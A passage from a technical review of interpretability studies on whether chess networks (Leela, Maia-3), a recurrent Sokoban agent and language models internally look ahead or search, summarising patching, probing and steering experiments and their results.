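Cruz extended these tests to longer lines in the same network, using another 2,200 puzzles with principal variations of seven moves, four by the solver and three by the opponent. Overwriting the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move the effect was small, and a probe identified the landing square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The often-quoted figure of seven moves is therefore the furthest point at which any trace of look-ahead was found. The evidence is strong for the third move and mixed for the fifth.

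The effect depends on where the pieces land. It is strongest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the solver then plays on another square. It is weaker when three successive moves land on three different squares, and weakest when the solver recaptures on the square where the opponent has just moved. Cruz found this order for moves one to three, again for moves three to five, and less clearly for moves five to seven. Head 12 also carries information back from the fifth move's square in some puzzles, and occasionally from the seventh's.

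This repetition is some of the better evidence against a large set of memorized combinations, since there is no obvious reason why separate memories would show the same order at each distance. But the mechanism also seems to vary with the type of line, unlike a search routine that treats all lines alike. Head 12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head stood out. Cruz accepts that the results can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

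Overwriting the landing squares of the opponent's moves had little effect in either study, although Cruz could read those squares with probes. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply from the network's computation doesn't make the first move look worse. The second suggestion is reasonable. If the network no longer represented the pawn's capture of the knight, that capture could not count against the knight move. A search program would behave similarly, because it scores a move by the opponent's best reply, and removing that reply cannot lower the score.

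### Solutions that the last layers override

The evidence of look-ahead so far comes from puzzles that the network solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek investigated puzzles it fails to solve. They extracted a policy from every layer of the same network, numbered 0 to 14, by silencing the output of all later layers, a technique called the logit lens. They also extracted a policy that used only the encoded input, and entered the resulting 16 players in a tournament.

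| Policy read after | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The last three layers account for 60% of the total gain. In the first of these layers, head 12 carries information back from later moves, so look-ahead may contribute to this late gain. The ratings can't establish this, because the logit lens shows only what the network's output stage can already read. Earlier layers may compute a lot of useful information in a form that only later layers can use.

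In many puzzles, the network ranks the right move first in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using selection criteria close to those of the original look-ahead study, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. In one example, a winning rook sacrifice has a probability of 88% after layer 10 and 61% after layer 13, but 12% in the final output, where a safe rook check ranks first with 40%. Sacrifices occur in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chooses a quiet move.

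An intermediate layer could find the right move by luck, because there are many layers and the early ones tend to favour captures and checks, which often win in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, by a criterion that a random square would meet only 5% of the time.

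Look-ahead could be present without having produced the intermediate solution. One test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Zeroing the single weight in head 12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for zeroing the head's other weights. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a head of layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%. Both 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds on the share of solutions that depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes. The test doesn't show how many of the remaining solutions came from something simpler.

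To find out what overrides the solutions, the researchers used the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change each term. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers then estimated the direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way after layer 13. This steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it corrected 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

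Part of this success probably has little to do with look-ahead. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any change that made the network play these moves more often would help. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their steering directions just favour captures, checks and sacrifices. This bias explained some of the effect, but the three most effective safety-related directions worked better than it would predict. A more direct test would be to steer the network while cutting the look-ahead connections. If the recovered solutions disappeared, they must have depended on look-ahead.

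The results still make it difficult to treat look-ahead as the network's decision procedure. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gives the winning move a probability of 5.8%, and zeroing the single weight in head 12 reduces this to 1.0%. Look-ahead raises the move's probability almost sixfold, but the network still prefers another move, so a researcher who knew only that look-ahead was working would predict the wrong move. Look-ahead seems to be one influence on a move's score, alongside general preferences about risk and material that can outweigh it.

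Forgotten puzzles also show where the compression of search has failed. When Sandmann and colleagues took these positions and ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training objective would have rewarded the right move if such positions had come up. They probably never did, and a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games carried over to positions where it doesn't. Adding explicit search corrects most of the errors. The complete engine found 53.7% of the solutions with 8 nodes of search, 92.0% with 128 and 97.8% with 800.

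### Deeper computation without longer look-ahead

If stronger play comes from looking further ahead, a network might need more layers to play well. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players of different strengths. Its input includes an Elo rating, so a researcher can raise its skill from 700 to 2500 without changing any parameters. Litman used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads each.

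Litman removed each head in turn, measured the change in the score of a chosen move, and calculated the average depth of the computation as

sum of (layer number × effect) / sum of effects.

Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1. The average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to 4, even though the effect in layer 2 hasn't changed.

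Similarly, when the rating in Maia-3 rose from 700 to 2500, the computation behind forks of the king and queen moved deeper by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the forking piece, with the largest shift for knight forks. The effect of one head in layer 2 stayed roughly constant, while the effects of two deeper heads grew between four and eight times. The computation behind blunders also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network became less likely to play them, so rising confidence in a move can't explain the shift.

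Litman points out that this resembles van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But a layer doesn't correspond to a move, and the rest of the data don't suggest a longer look-ahead. Litman compared the shift for each puzzle's solution with the shift for the network's best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For knight forks it was 0.51. A network could recognize a fork from geometry alone, and one of the two deeper heads follows the knight's pattern of movement, so in this case more skill seems to mean more specialized recognition.

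These figures describe how the computation shifts with skill. They don't show how many layers a mate in three needs at a given rating, and they cover only attention heads in one fairly small network. Maia-3 learned from human games, not from the output of a search program, so it isn't distilled search. Its results are a reason not to treat deep computation in Leela as evidence of deep planning.

### Does the network compare lines?

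Cruz made the most direct attempt to test whether the network compares lines. The test used puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted how both lines would continue with fairly high confidence. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on different squares, and the main line could not end in mate. About 600 of more than 4 million puzzles qualified, and the four groups Cruz plots contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

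Overwriting the landing square of either line's third move often made the network more likely to play the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to hold information about both lines. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines.

It is less clear whether the network compares the two lines, because a move's probability depends on the scores of all the other moves. Suppose that A and B each have 45% and the remaining moves share 10%. If patching B's third move lowers B's score by 1 without changing any other score, B falls to 23%, A rises to 63% and the remaining moves rise to a combined 14%. A's log-odds rise by 0.73 even though its score has not changed. This effect does not require the two lines to interact before the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

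A researcher could check this by patching B's line and measuring whether the ratio of A's probability to the combined probability of the remaining moves changes. In the example, that ratio is 4.5 both before and after the patch. A change would suggest that the network had adjusted its evaluation of A in response to B. The log-odds that Cruz reports can't show whether this happened.

Cruz's ablations suggest that the lines mostly stay separate. Head 12 carried information from A's third move to A's first, and from B's third move to B's first, with little crossing between the lines. Some crossing appeared in positions Cruz constructed by hand, where both first moves led to mate. But the network sometimes missed both mates in these positions, so it's hard to read the crossing as a careful comparison.

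Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They approximated every attention and feed-forward module of BT4 with a large set of features. Each feature is active on only a few squares and often has a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they selected the 100 features that most influenced its probability. They then divided the number of features the two sets shared by the number of distinct features across both sets. The average was 7.05%, which means the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features. Random sets would have had an overlap of 0.17%.

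Features for one candidate move also had little effect on features for the other. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average and features for the other move by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

The overlap was higher in close positions (8.4%) than in clear ones (1.6%). Comparing moves matters most when the choice is close, so the difference might be a sign of interaction. It could also be another effect of using probabilities, since a feature that raises the probability of one of two leading moves automatically lowers the other's. These figures are averages over many features, so a few features that did compare the moves could easily go unnoticed.

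Separate processing doesn't rule out search. A network could evaluate several lines side by side and then let the output stage pick the highest score. This would count as internal search if each score reflected an evaluation of the future in its own line, but evidence of such evaluation is missing. In the closest experiment, Lin and colleagues used the position described earlier, where BT4 gives only 28.8% to an immediate mate by the queen on h7. They found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook and copied its activity onto h7, so that the network treated the square as defended. The probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. The edit changed a predicted consequence of the move, whether the opponent can recapture, and the network's choice shifted in the right direction, but this consequence is only one reply ahead.

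The same position also shows how much the process can differ from search. White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but removing it raises the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 91.7%. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn has almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes White's defence look secure and biases the network towards cautious moves. A program that compared outcomes would play the mate with or without the pawn. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves more than 99% of mates in one.

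For each forgotten puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the right move and on the position after the move the network had chosen. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move more highly. In the rook sacrifice example, it gives a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.8% after the check it chose. The network would have chosen correctly if it had compared the two positions in advance as well as it evaluates them once they are on the board.

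On puzzles the network fails, its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% before the first move and 75.6% after the right one. A search that assumed best play would value the original position at 75.6% or more on average. The network's 21.6% is close to 23.0%, which Sandmann and colleagues got by averaging the values after every legal move, weighted by how likely the network is to play it. So on these puzzles, the network's estimate also reflects the moves it is likely to play more than the best move available. It might compare moves better in other positions. On puzzles it solves, its average estimate is 63.0% before the first move, which is closer to the 88.6% it gives after the right one.

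These results make it likely that the network sometimes represents two lines at once and scores their first moves largely independently. There is little evidence so far that it compares the two lines' values before the output stage, and the forgotten puzzles show that any such comparison is unreliable.

### Predictions met and tests still undone

The table applies the earlier predictions about learned reflexes, partial look-ahead and search to one-pass chess networks.

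| Test | Result so far | Accounts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the required depth grows | Declines gradually with the length of the mate | All three |
| Extra test-time compute | Not possible within a single fixed pass | All three |
| Altering a represented future action | Damaging the third move's square makes the right first move less likely | Partial look-ahead or search |
| Evaluating and comparing several futures | Signs of two lines, but no separate values for them | Partial look-ahead, or a small and unreliable search |
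| Changed rewards or rules | Not tested in these five studies | Undecided |
| Transfer to larger problems | Not tested in these five studies | Undecided |

Partial look-ahead fits the evidence best, at least for tactical puzzles. In the third row, overwriting h4 with activations from a board where the knight move fails makes that move less likely, but the same would happen if h4 held some other fact that the move depends on. A better experiment would replace the representation of the follow-up with that of one that makes a different first move correct. A network that looks ahead should then switch to that move. Cruz's puzzles with two lines would suit this test because both first moves are already candidates.

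The test for comparison described earlier lowers the value of the preferred line until the network should switch to another line. This requires a separate value for each line, so researchers would first have to find where the network represents these values, if it does. They can't use the value output instead, because it gives one number for the whole position.

None of these studies measured how often look-ahead affects moves in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues list this as a limitation, and later look-ahead experiments also rely on puzzles. A network that looks ahead in sharp tactical positions could still play most of its moves from learned patterns. Applying the patching test to random game positions would give a rough estimate, although many such positions have no single best line to look for.

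The role of search in training is also unknown. None of these studies tested the ChessBench network for look-ahead. Maia-3 would be a useful contrast because it learned from human moves. The cleanest experiment would train two copies of one network on the same positions, one to predict human moves and the other to predict the results of a search, and then run the same patching and probing tests on both. If only the copy trained on search represented later moves, that would be good evidence that learning to predict search results teaches a network to look ahead. If both did, look-ahead may be useful for predicting strong moves, whatever their source.

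## Evidence from recurrent networks that solve Sokoban

The clearest example of a network that generates possible futures and chooses between them is one that learned to play Sokoban without any search to learn from. In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull a box, push two at once or push one into a wall. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost even though the player can keep moving.

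The order of pushes matters too. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns a point at once, but it may seal off a corridor with another box behind it. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor. A typical solution takes about 30 steps, so a bad first push may not look like a mistake until much later.

### A network trained by reward alone

A DeepMind team led by Arthur Guez introduced the network in *An investigation of model-free planning* and named it DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The best-studied version has three of these layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue a computation while it plays. In each layer,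 a square's numbers depend mainly on those of the squares around it, so detailed information about a route spreads about one square per layer.

The network learned from its own play. After each action a, training shifted the parameters θ in the direction

(g − v) · ∇ ln π(a | h; θ),

where h is the history of positions so far, g is the score that followed and v is the score that the network had predicted. An action that turned out better than predicted became more probable. The update uses only the score that followed the action, whereas visit shares from MCTS reflect consequences that a search has already worked out.

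This makes the DRC the hardest case for an account based on compressing an existing search. If the DRC looks ahead, it must have learned to do so some other way. A defender of the compression account could reply that the DRC only reacts, and the DRC's results alone don't rule this out.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels, while a ResNet, a deep network without recurrence, solved 96%. Networks with planning built into their structure did worse. One designed to imagine future moves solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%. When the DRC faced seven boxes after training on four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer that ran once per move.

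Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger DRC, with nine layers that each ran once per move, solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

### Extra thinking time and pacing

Researchers can give the DRC more computation by showing it the opening position several times and ignoring the moves it outputs, so its memory keeps updating while the board stays the same. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The original study had found a gain of about 5%, and none for a simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory.

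Thinking steps helped more on levels with longer solutions. On the levels that the DRC solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The number of thinking steps a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, had to examine, so the DRC probably doesn't work through positions the way A* does.

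The gain may be small partly because the agent already takes extra time without help. It sometimes walks in a loop back to the same square without touching a box, although each step loses it 0.1 points in this version of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the loops began within the first five steps.

Several experiments suggest that the loops give the agent more time to think. Adding six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still instead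 of walking in loops, while the total time spent standing still or looping stayed roughly constant.

The plans researchers could read from the network also improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at comparable times outside them. This is weaker evidence, because the plans were worse when a loop began, so they had more room to improve.

Pacing alone could be a reflex, such as a learned rule to wander when no push looks good. Bush and colleagues built levels that test more directly what the extra time does. The agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. The corridor leads to another box and target, and pushing the first box onto the near target blocks it, so the agent must push that box aside. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it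 was 10 and three when it was 14.

Each extra step therefore added about four squares to the length of corridor that the agent could handle. We would not expect a fixed set of reactions to improve this way. The levels also follow the same design, so unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation than it was for deep chess puzzles, although very long corridors may have been rare in training. The result is consistent with a process that spreads from the far end of the corridor and affects the first push once it reaches the entrance, but it doesn't show that the process compares alternatives.

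### Reading the plan and rewriting it

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to find such a process in their own copy of the DRC. For each square, one kind predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers in one layer's memory for that square.

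For a fairer comparison with the raw board, the researchers also included the eight surrounding squares in each probe's input. They scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both missed and false predictions and is 1 when there are none. Probes on the middle layer scored 0.93 or 0.94 for each push direction, while probes on the raw board scored 0.40 to 0.42. Most of the information about future pushes therefore came from the network's computation.

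On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read at least 90% of box moves from the DRC 50 steps before they happened, much further ahead than anyone has found in the chess networks. The DRC seems to store its plan like a route drawn on a map, with an arrow on each square, rather than as a list of 50 moves. When Bush and colleagues tried to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, probes on a whole layer did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. With a plan stored on the map, the network can mark a push 50 steps away without simulating the 49 steps before it.

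The arrows change while the network computes. In one level, they first marked a route for a box through a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within two steps, they marked a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the network first assigned two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time.

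Bush and colleagues also changed the board partway through a level. In all five published examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network updated its plan in three examples and kept the old one in two. Those two failures suggest the memory can preserve a plan that the network would not form if it started from the new board. The researchers built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so we can't tell from them how often such revisions happen in ordinary play.

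The researchers tested whether the plan controls behaviour by editing it. A trained probe contains a pattern of 32 numbers for each answer, such as "never" or "left", and adding that pattern to the memory at a square pushes the network towards that answer. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the "never" pattern along the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the average success rates over 200 levels of each type, with patterns from random probes of similar strength as a control.

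| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, though for the agent's path their success varied greatly between probes. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can disrupt the network's plan to take it. The trained probes still did much better in nearly every case, though their advantage was least convincing for the box's route in layer 1.

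Another experiment comes close to a test that hasn't been done in chess, which is to replace one represented future action with another. It used 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. The researchers added a representation of only a later action, the agent's step into the corridor. When they did this in layer 2, the agent usually pushed the box aside and solved the level. A learned reflex can't easily explain this result. But the edited square is also where the wrong push would have put the box, so the edit may have worked partly by discouraging that push.

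Hand-built levels might make a network easier to steer, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested 24,000 cases from hard levels, using a more precise way of editing the activations. Their changes to the box plan produced the intended move in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without obviously getting the box stuck. Changes to the agent's path worked in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures. The box routes seem to be the main plan, with the agent's steps worked out around them. When the researchers stopped editing, the network often returned to a better plan.

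Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training, up to 50 million. The versions from which they could read plans more accurately also gained more from extra thinking time. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since many abilities improve together early in training.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without showing them the published results. On average, the teams rediscovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings, but they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

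### How the weights build a route

That two-ended growth is visible in the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the DRC's 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 channels carry parts of a route, and they call these path channels. A high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

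Short-term path channels hold moves due within about 10 steps, and long-term path channels hold moves about 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes that cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one has happened, then transfers to a short-term channel.

The network builds routes with kernels, small tables of weights that a layer applies in the same way at every square. In a made-up example, the box is at A and the target is at H, with open floor around the grid so that the agent can get behind the box.

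| A (box) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | wall | E |
| F | G | H (target) |

The box can go right and then down, through B, C and E, or down and then right, through D, F and G. The network would find and choose a route in roughly four stages:

1. One set of kernels responds to the box and the target. It marks "right" and "down" at A, since the box could start either way. It also marks "down" at E and "right" at G, since either push would put the box on the target.
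2. Plan-extension kernels copy each mark to the next square. Working forwards from the box, they add "right" at B and "down" at D. Working backwards from the target, they add "down" at C and "right" at F. The two halves of each route now meet.
3. Walls, boxes and targets add negative numbers to the path channels, which stop the marks from spreading where a box can't or needn't go.
4. "Right" and "down" are now both active at A, where the agent can make only one of these pushes. Each direction suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

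Suppose that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and that in each round a direction gains half of its lead over the other or loses half of its deficit:

new strength = old strength + 0.5 × (old strength − rival's old strength).

The gap doubles every round. After four rounds, "down" is at 0.82 and "right" is at 0.18, and after five, "right" is below zero. The real network uses a more complicated rule with a similar effect. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both routes appear and one take over within a couple of steps. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

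The same kernels can remove a route. If C were a wall, "right" would spread from A to B and then reach a negative number at C. The kernels that normally extend a route backwards would carry that negative number to B and then to A, so "right" would fade and leave "down" as the only choice. This is a form of backtracking, because a dead end several squares away changes the choice at the start.

The researchers traced this process in a 20-by-20 level where a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. The negative signal weakened the route, and another formed from an earlier fork. When they forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, on routes that had just weakened next to a negative square. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9%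 for short-term channels, where negative numbers also have other functions.

Networks learn this mechanism early in training and fairly reliably. The competition between directions emerged after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four other DRC networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same competition.

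### Erasing the route and enlarging the board

To find out how much the DRC depends on its stored routes, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels' memory of the previous step. The network could still recompute those channels from the current board. Its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased the memory of a random 37 of them, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

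Without its stored routes, the network still solved more than 40% as many levels as it did with them. It could have solved these levels by planning rather than by reflex, because the nine layers that run before each move are enough to work out a short route from scratch.

Larger boards test whether the network learned a general procedure or one that only works at the size it trained on. The kernels can run on a board of any size, but the stage that turns their results into a move can't. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced that stage with a small probe. The modified network solved 221 of the 486 levels in a public collection that fit within the original 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer walls. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On levels with one long zigzag path, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above,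 however many thinking steps it had.

A search program limited only by time would have solved the larger zigzags when given more time. In the DRC, the marks weaken as the kernels copy them, and they fade out after 10 to 15 squares. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the kernels that update the memory by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level, which has 16 times the area of the training boards. The main text of their paper gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the detailed results show that the network succeeded at 1.2 and that its plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

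This result is some of the best evidence that the network does not rely on a large collection of stored reactions. Strengthening one group of weights by a fifth would be unlikely to supply the right reactions for thousands of new positions. But it would help if the network already has a general way of extending routes and the signal is too weak to go far. The experiment covered only a few specially designed levels, and the network failed again on much larger ones.

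### How much of a search is it?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search. They had found no separate value for each plan and no sign that the network represented several plans at once. In later work, they found competing routes and proposed an explanation of how the network chooses between them.

| Part of a search | What the DRC does |
|---|---|
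| Generating possible futures | Extends several routes at once, from boxes and from targets |
| Predicting what actions do | Encodes how a push moves a box and where obstacles stop it, apparently without building a full board for each future position |
| Evaluating futures | Strengthens routes that connect and weakens those that hit obstacles, but doesn't score their length |
| Comparing futures | Makes directions compete at a square |
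| Giving up on dead ends | Sends negative signals back along a route |
| Coordinating several boxes | Does this often, by a mechanism that researchers can't yet explain |

Evaluation is the crudest part of the network's planning. Taufeeque and colleagues tested how it compares routes by placing two unfinished ones in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter route when the longer one was three squares short and the shorter one was still two. Each step loses 0.1 points, so the shorter route would have scored higher both times. The DRC usually finds short routes only because they tend to connect to the target first.

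The experiment is still evidence that the network compares routes, because its choice switched from one to the other when the researchers changed how complete the routes were. In the chess networks, two candidate lines hardly affected each other before the output stage, whereas in the DRC the choice between two routes depends on connections that let one suppress the other. But this suppression happens at individual squares, and nobody has found a stage that compares complete plans for all four boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

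"Bounded search" describes the DRC better than "amortized planning". The network generates alternative routes, rejects some and selects among the rest through competition, which is a simple form of internal search. It also meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, and Taufeeque and colleagues even call it a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Its search is bounded because routes fade with distance and the network has limited time before an irreversible push.

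"Amortized planning" could apply only in a looser sense. Training produces the kernels in advance, and they contain general knowledge about how boxes move and a preference for straight lines, but the network still has to work out the route in each new level. *An investigation of model-free planning* describes the DRC's planning as amortized, but uses the word to mean that the network spreads the work over many steps of play.

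The DRC therefore shows that a network can learn to search without a search algorithm to imitate, though Sokoban makes this unusually easy. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Chess usually has no fixed end point to work back from, and an opponent can interfere with any plan. Recurrence may not be essential, because both research groups also found signs of plans in ResNets that play Sokoban. But Taufeeque and colleagues traced the kernels only in DRC networks, so it isn't known whether routes also compete in a network without recurrence.

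## Evidence from language models that prepare later words

A language model usually learns by predicting the next token of existing text, not by imitating a search program or solving puzzles. But people planned much of that text. A poet may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, so a model might have to prepare the rhyme too in order to predict such lines well. If it does, training has compressed some of the results of human planning, even though the text doesn't record the planning itself.

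### Why next-word training can reward preparation

When a transformer predicts the twentieth word of a text, its attention heads can read the activations it computed at the first nineteen. The activations at word 12 therefore have two uses. They help predict word 13, and they stay available for every later prediction. Training minimizes the total loss

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ,

where Lᵢ measures the error in predicting word i. If a computation at word 12 does nothing for word 13 but improves the prediction of word 20, it still lowers the total, so training can strengthen it.

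In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "pre-caching" for extra work a model does to prepare for later words. They contrast it with breadcrumbs, which are features that help with the next word and also happen to help later. In a news story about a trial, for example, representing the topic as law helps with the next word and many after it. A probe could then predict some of those later words even though the model had done nothing extra to prepare for them.

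Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by training "myopic" transformers. They let these models read their earlier activations but blocked the training signal that would shape those activations for later use. Pre-caching matters more when a myopic model performs much worse than an ordinary one.

They first used an artificial task in which the model reads a series of random numbers and must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. An ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.0074. The myopic one had an error of 1.26, the same as a model that always outputs zero. The ordinary model had computed each sine when it read the number, so it only had to add up ten results later. It did this even in a version that required the sum so rarely that about 90% of the sines would never be used.

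The difference between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on English text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't read earlier positions reached 5.33. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 27, 30 and 206. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. The myopic model kept 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from reading earlier words, so breadcrumbs account for most of that reduction in a model this small.

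The gap grew with model size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started these runs from models already trained in the ordinary way, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-cached features, and the gap could be an underestimate.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, give another reason why a feature can appear before a model needs it. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others. This effect, which they call circuit sharing, can leave information about later tokens in the activations even when no training signal rewards preparation at that point.

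In small models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. That gap is more than six times the one in GPT-2, which seems to conflict with the finding that pre-caching matters little in small models. The data and models differed, but the difference in training method may matter more. Wu and colleagues still let errors at later positions adjust the weights that read earlier positions, while Rofin and colleagues also blocked that signal, which restricts the model more. Even so, Rofin and colleagues' myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones, so simple grammar doesn't seem to require pre-caching.

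Rofin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They switched off individual features and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features with mostly delayed effects were less useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead than those with immediate effects. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result also means that reading a later word from the activations is poor evidence that the model prepared it.

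These are averages over ordinary text, most of which may need little preparation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that preparation depends on the task. The computation before the first output was mostly related to the next few tokens in models trained on artificial grammars, but it also carried a lot of information about much later tokens in models trained to find paths through graphs.

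### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Rhyming couplets are useful for testing whether a model prepares later words, because the second line must end in a rhyme with the first line, which is already in the model's context when the second begins. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a team at Anthropic tested its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, this way. The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the word "rabbit" were already active at the newline, the token that separates the two lines.

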